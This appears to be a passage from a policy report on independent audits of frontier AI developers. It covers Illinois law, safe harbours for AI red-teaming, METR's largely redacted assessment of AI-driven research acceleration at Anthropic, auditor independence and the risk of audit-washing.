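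The law also gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report (DLA Piper, 2026). But developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so the attorney general might still obtain it in an investigation. The public would have more difficulty, because the law exempts some of the information from freedom-of-information requests.

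The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start before they know what to audit against. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", which a company could do while letting an auditor see very little.

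### Trade secrets and terms of service

Owners often cite trade secrecy as their reason for refusing access. Under both EU and American law, information is a trade secret if few people know it, it is valuable for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement doesn't end the protection. So trade-secret law gives the retailer a good reason to restrict what an auditor publishes, but a much weaker reason to keep the auditor out.

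The law generally allows people to learn a product's secrets by studying a copy they obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids it. Terms of service are such contracts, and they typically ban reverse engineering, automated collection of outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards. Many also ban false identities. An auditor who opened accounts posing as 50 different customers to test how a chatbot treats different dialects could break several of these rules.

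Breaking a website's terms of service to audit it is unlikely to be a crime in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination using invented job seekers. A federal court ruled that breaking the websites' terms would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But a company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

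*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages useful research. Some AI companies run access programmes for researchers, but a company that chooses its own critics can favour friendly ones. The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and reports flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts.

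The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack looks just like a criminal asking for help. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. The appeal would be much better for the dialect audit, because a retailer that could look up the auditor's accounts on a list of approved researchers could give those accounts better answers. With an appeal, the auditor would have to identify itself only after a suspension.

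In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks, because it thought the companies' control of their own services was the real obstacle. In January 2026, however, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

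Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days in normal cases. These terms address several complaints about ordinary API access. However, signing is voluntary, Meta has refused, and each signatory still sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators.

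### What METR saw and readers could not

An auditor with excellent access may still be unable to publish its evidence. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the analysis.

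METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

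Readers can examine that part of the argument but not most of the rest, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

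These disclosures show readers where the gaps are but don't help them judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore lack some of the most relevant evidence on whether the acceleration will continue.

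The access was still valuable, because it let METR make a criticism that required reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

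On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, requested METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In her reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), she says the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

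Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His letter (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) argues that a good reason not to publish material is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. This seems right, provided the committee can keep the material confidential. Anthropic's argument is stronger against publication, because a technique that speeds up one company's research could also speed up its competitors', and the committee is worried about faster progress. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents but have little power to enforce the order. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress use a subpoena, which a company in California would find much harder to ignore.

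The techniques in earlier sections could help with part of this problem. METR could publish a hash of the unredacted report so that a committee that later received a copy could confirm nobody had altered it. Anthropic could commit to its internal benchmark scores and prove that the published growth rate followed from them, which is practical because the calculation is tiny compared with running a language model. But neither method would show that the scores were genuine, and no proof can confirm that METR drew the right conclusion from 15 interviews.

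### How independent the auditors are

METR's terms have changed quickly. On 1 September 2026, it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, plus a few tests METR ran during ten working days of API access. METR (2026) says that it drafted the summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text. For a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. The November terms were better for readers because Anthropic could remove confidential facts but METR controlled the conclusions.

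Anthropic now gives METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions. This is close to the on-site inspection that Casper and colleagues recommended, and the auditor gives up much of its privacy in exchange for a closer look at the company.

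Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the conditions on shares and financial dependence more easily than the one on operational dependence, because it can't do this work without the companies' cooperation. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with them shaped its pilot. Accenture, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, is a consultancy that sells services built on Anthropic's models, so its independence needs more explanation than METR's.

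An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic then gave METR more access. But Anthropic could have ended the arrangement instead, and a less confident evaluator might have softened its criticism to avoid that. A legal duty such as Illinois's is better in this respect because the developer must have an audit every year, but the developer can still change auditors and would presumably prefer a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors from an approved list.

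### Levels of assurance, and the fear of empty audits

An "audit" could mean a week of questions through an API or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues at AVERI and elsewhere propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At the first level, the auditor has limited time and access and takes much of what the company says on trust. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and checks more of it independently. The highest level involves continuous checks strong enough to withstand deliberate deception, which might one day let rival countries verify a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

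The levels describe how much the auditor can rely on its own findings. Readers also need to know how much of the evidence they can inspect. METR's November assessment went deeper than most outside evaluations, but on the redacted points readers have little to rely on except METR's reputation. By contrast, Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's chatbot without special access, so anyone can repeat their tests.

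Industry's main public objection to compulsory audits is that nobody is ready to perform them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued against the Illinois bill's timetable, saying that no credible independent system of auditors yet existed (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Auditors are scarce, but the law leaves about 18 months to build up the profession, and firms have more reason to train auditors once someone is required to hire them.

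Cotra (2026), who wants more scrutiny, also worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that risk. An auditor may then have little to offer except its own opinion, and Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. She would rather companies published more of the evidence.

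This objection applies more strongly to audits of catastrophic risk than to the dialect audit, where the auditor can define and measure a gap in answer quality. But a narrow audit can also mislead when the developer sets the standard. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with vague promises could pass more easily than one with strict promises, and might then advertise the result. Goodman and Trehu (2022) call this kind of false reassurance "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. METR has tried to avoid contributing to it, and in earlier years said that it did not claim to have audited anyone.

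New York City's experience with compulsory audits is discouraging. Since 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that a search of 391 employers' websites found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.
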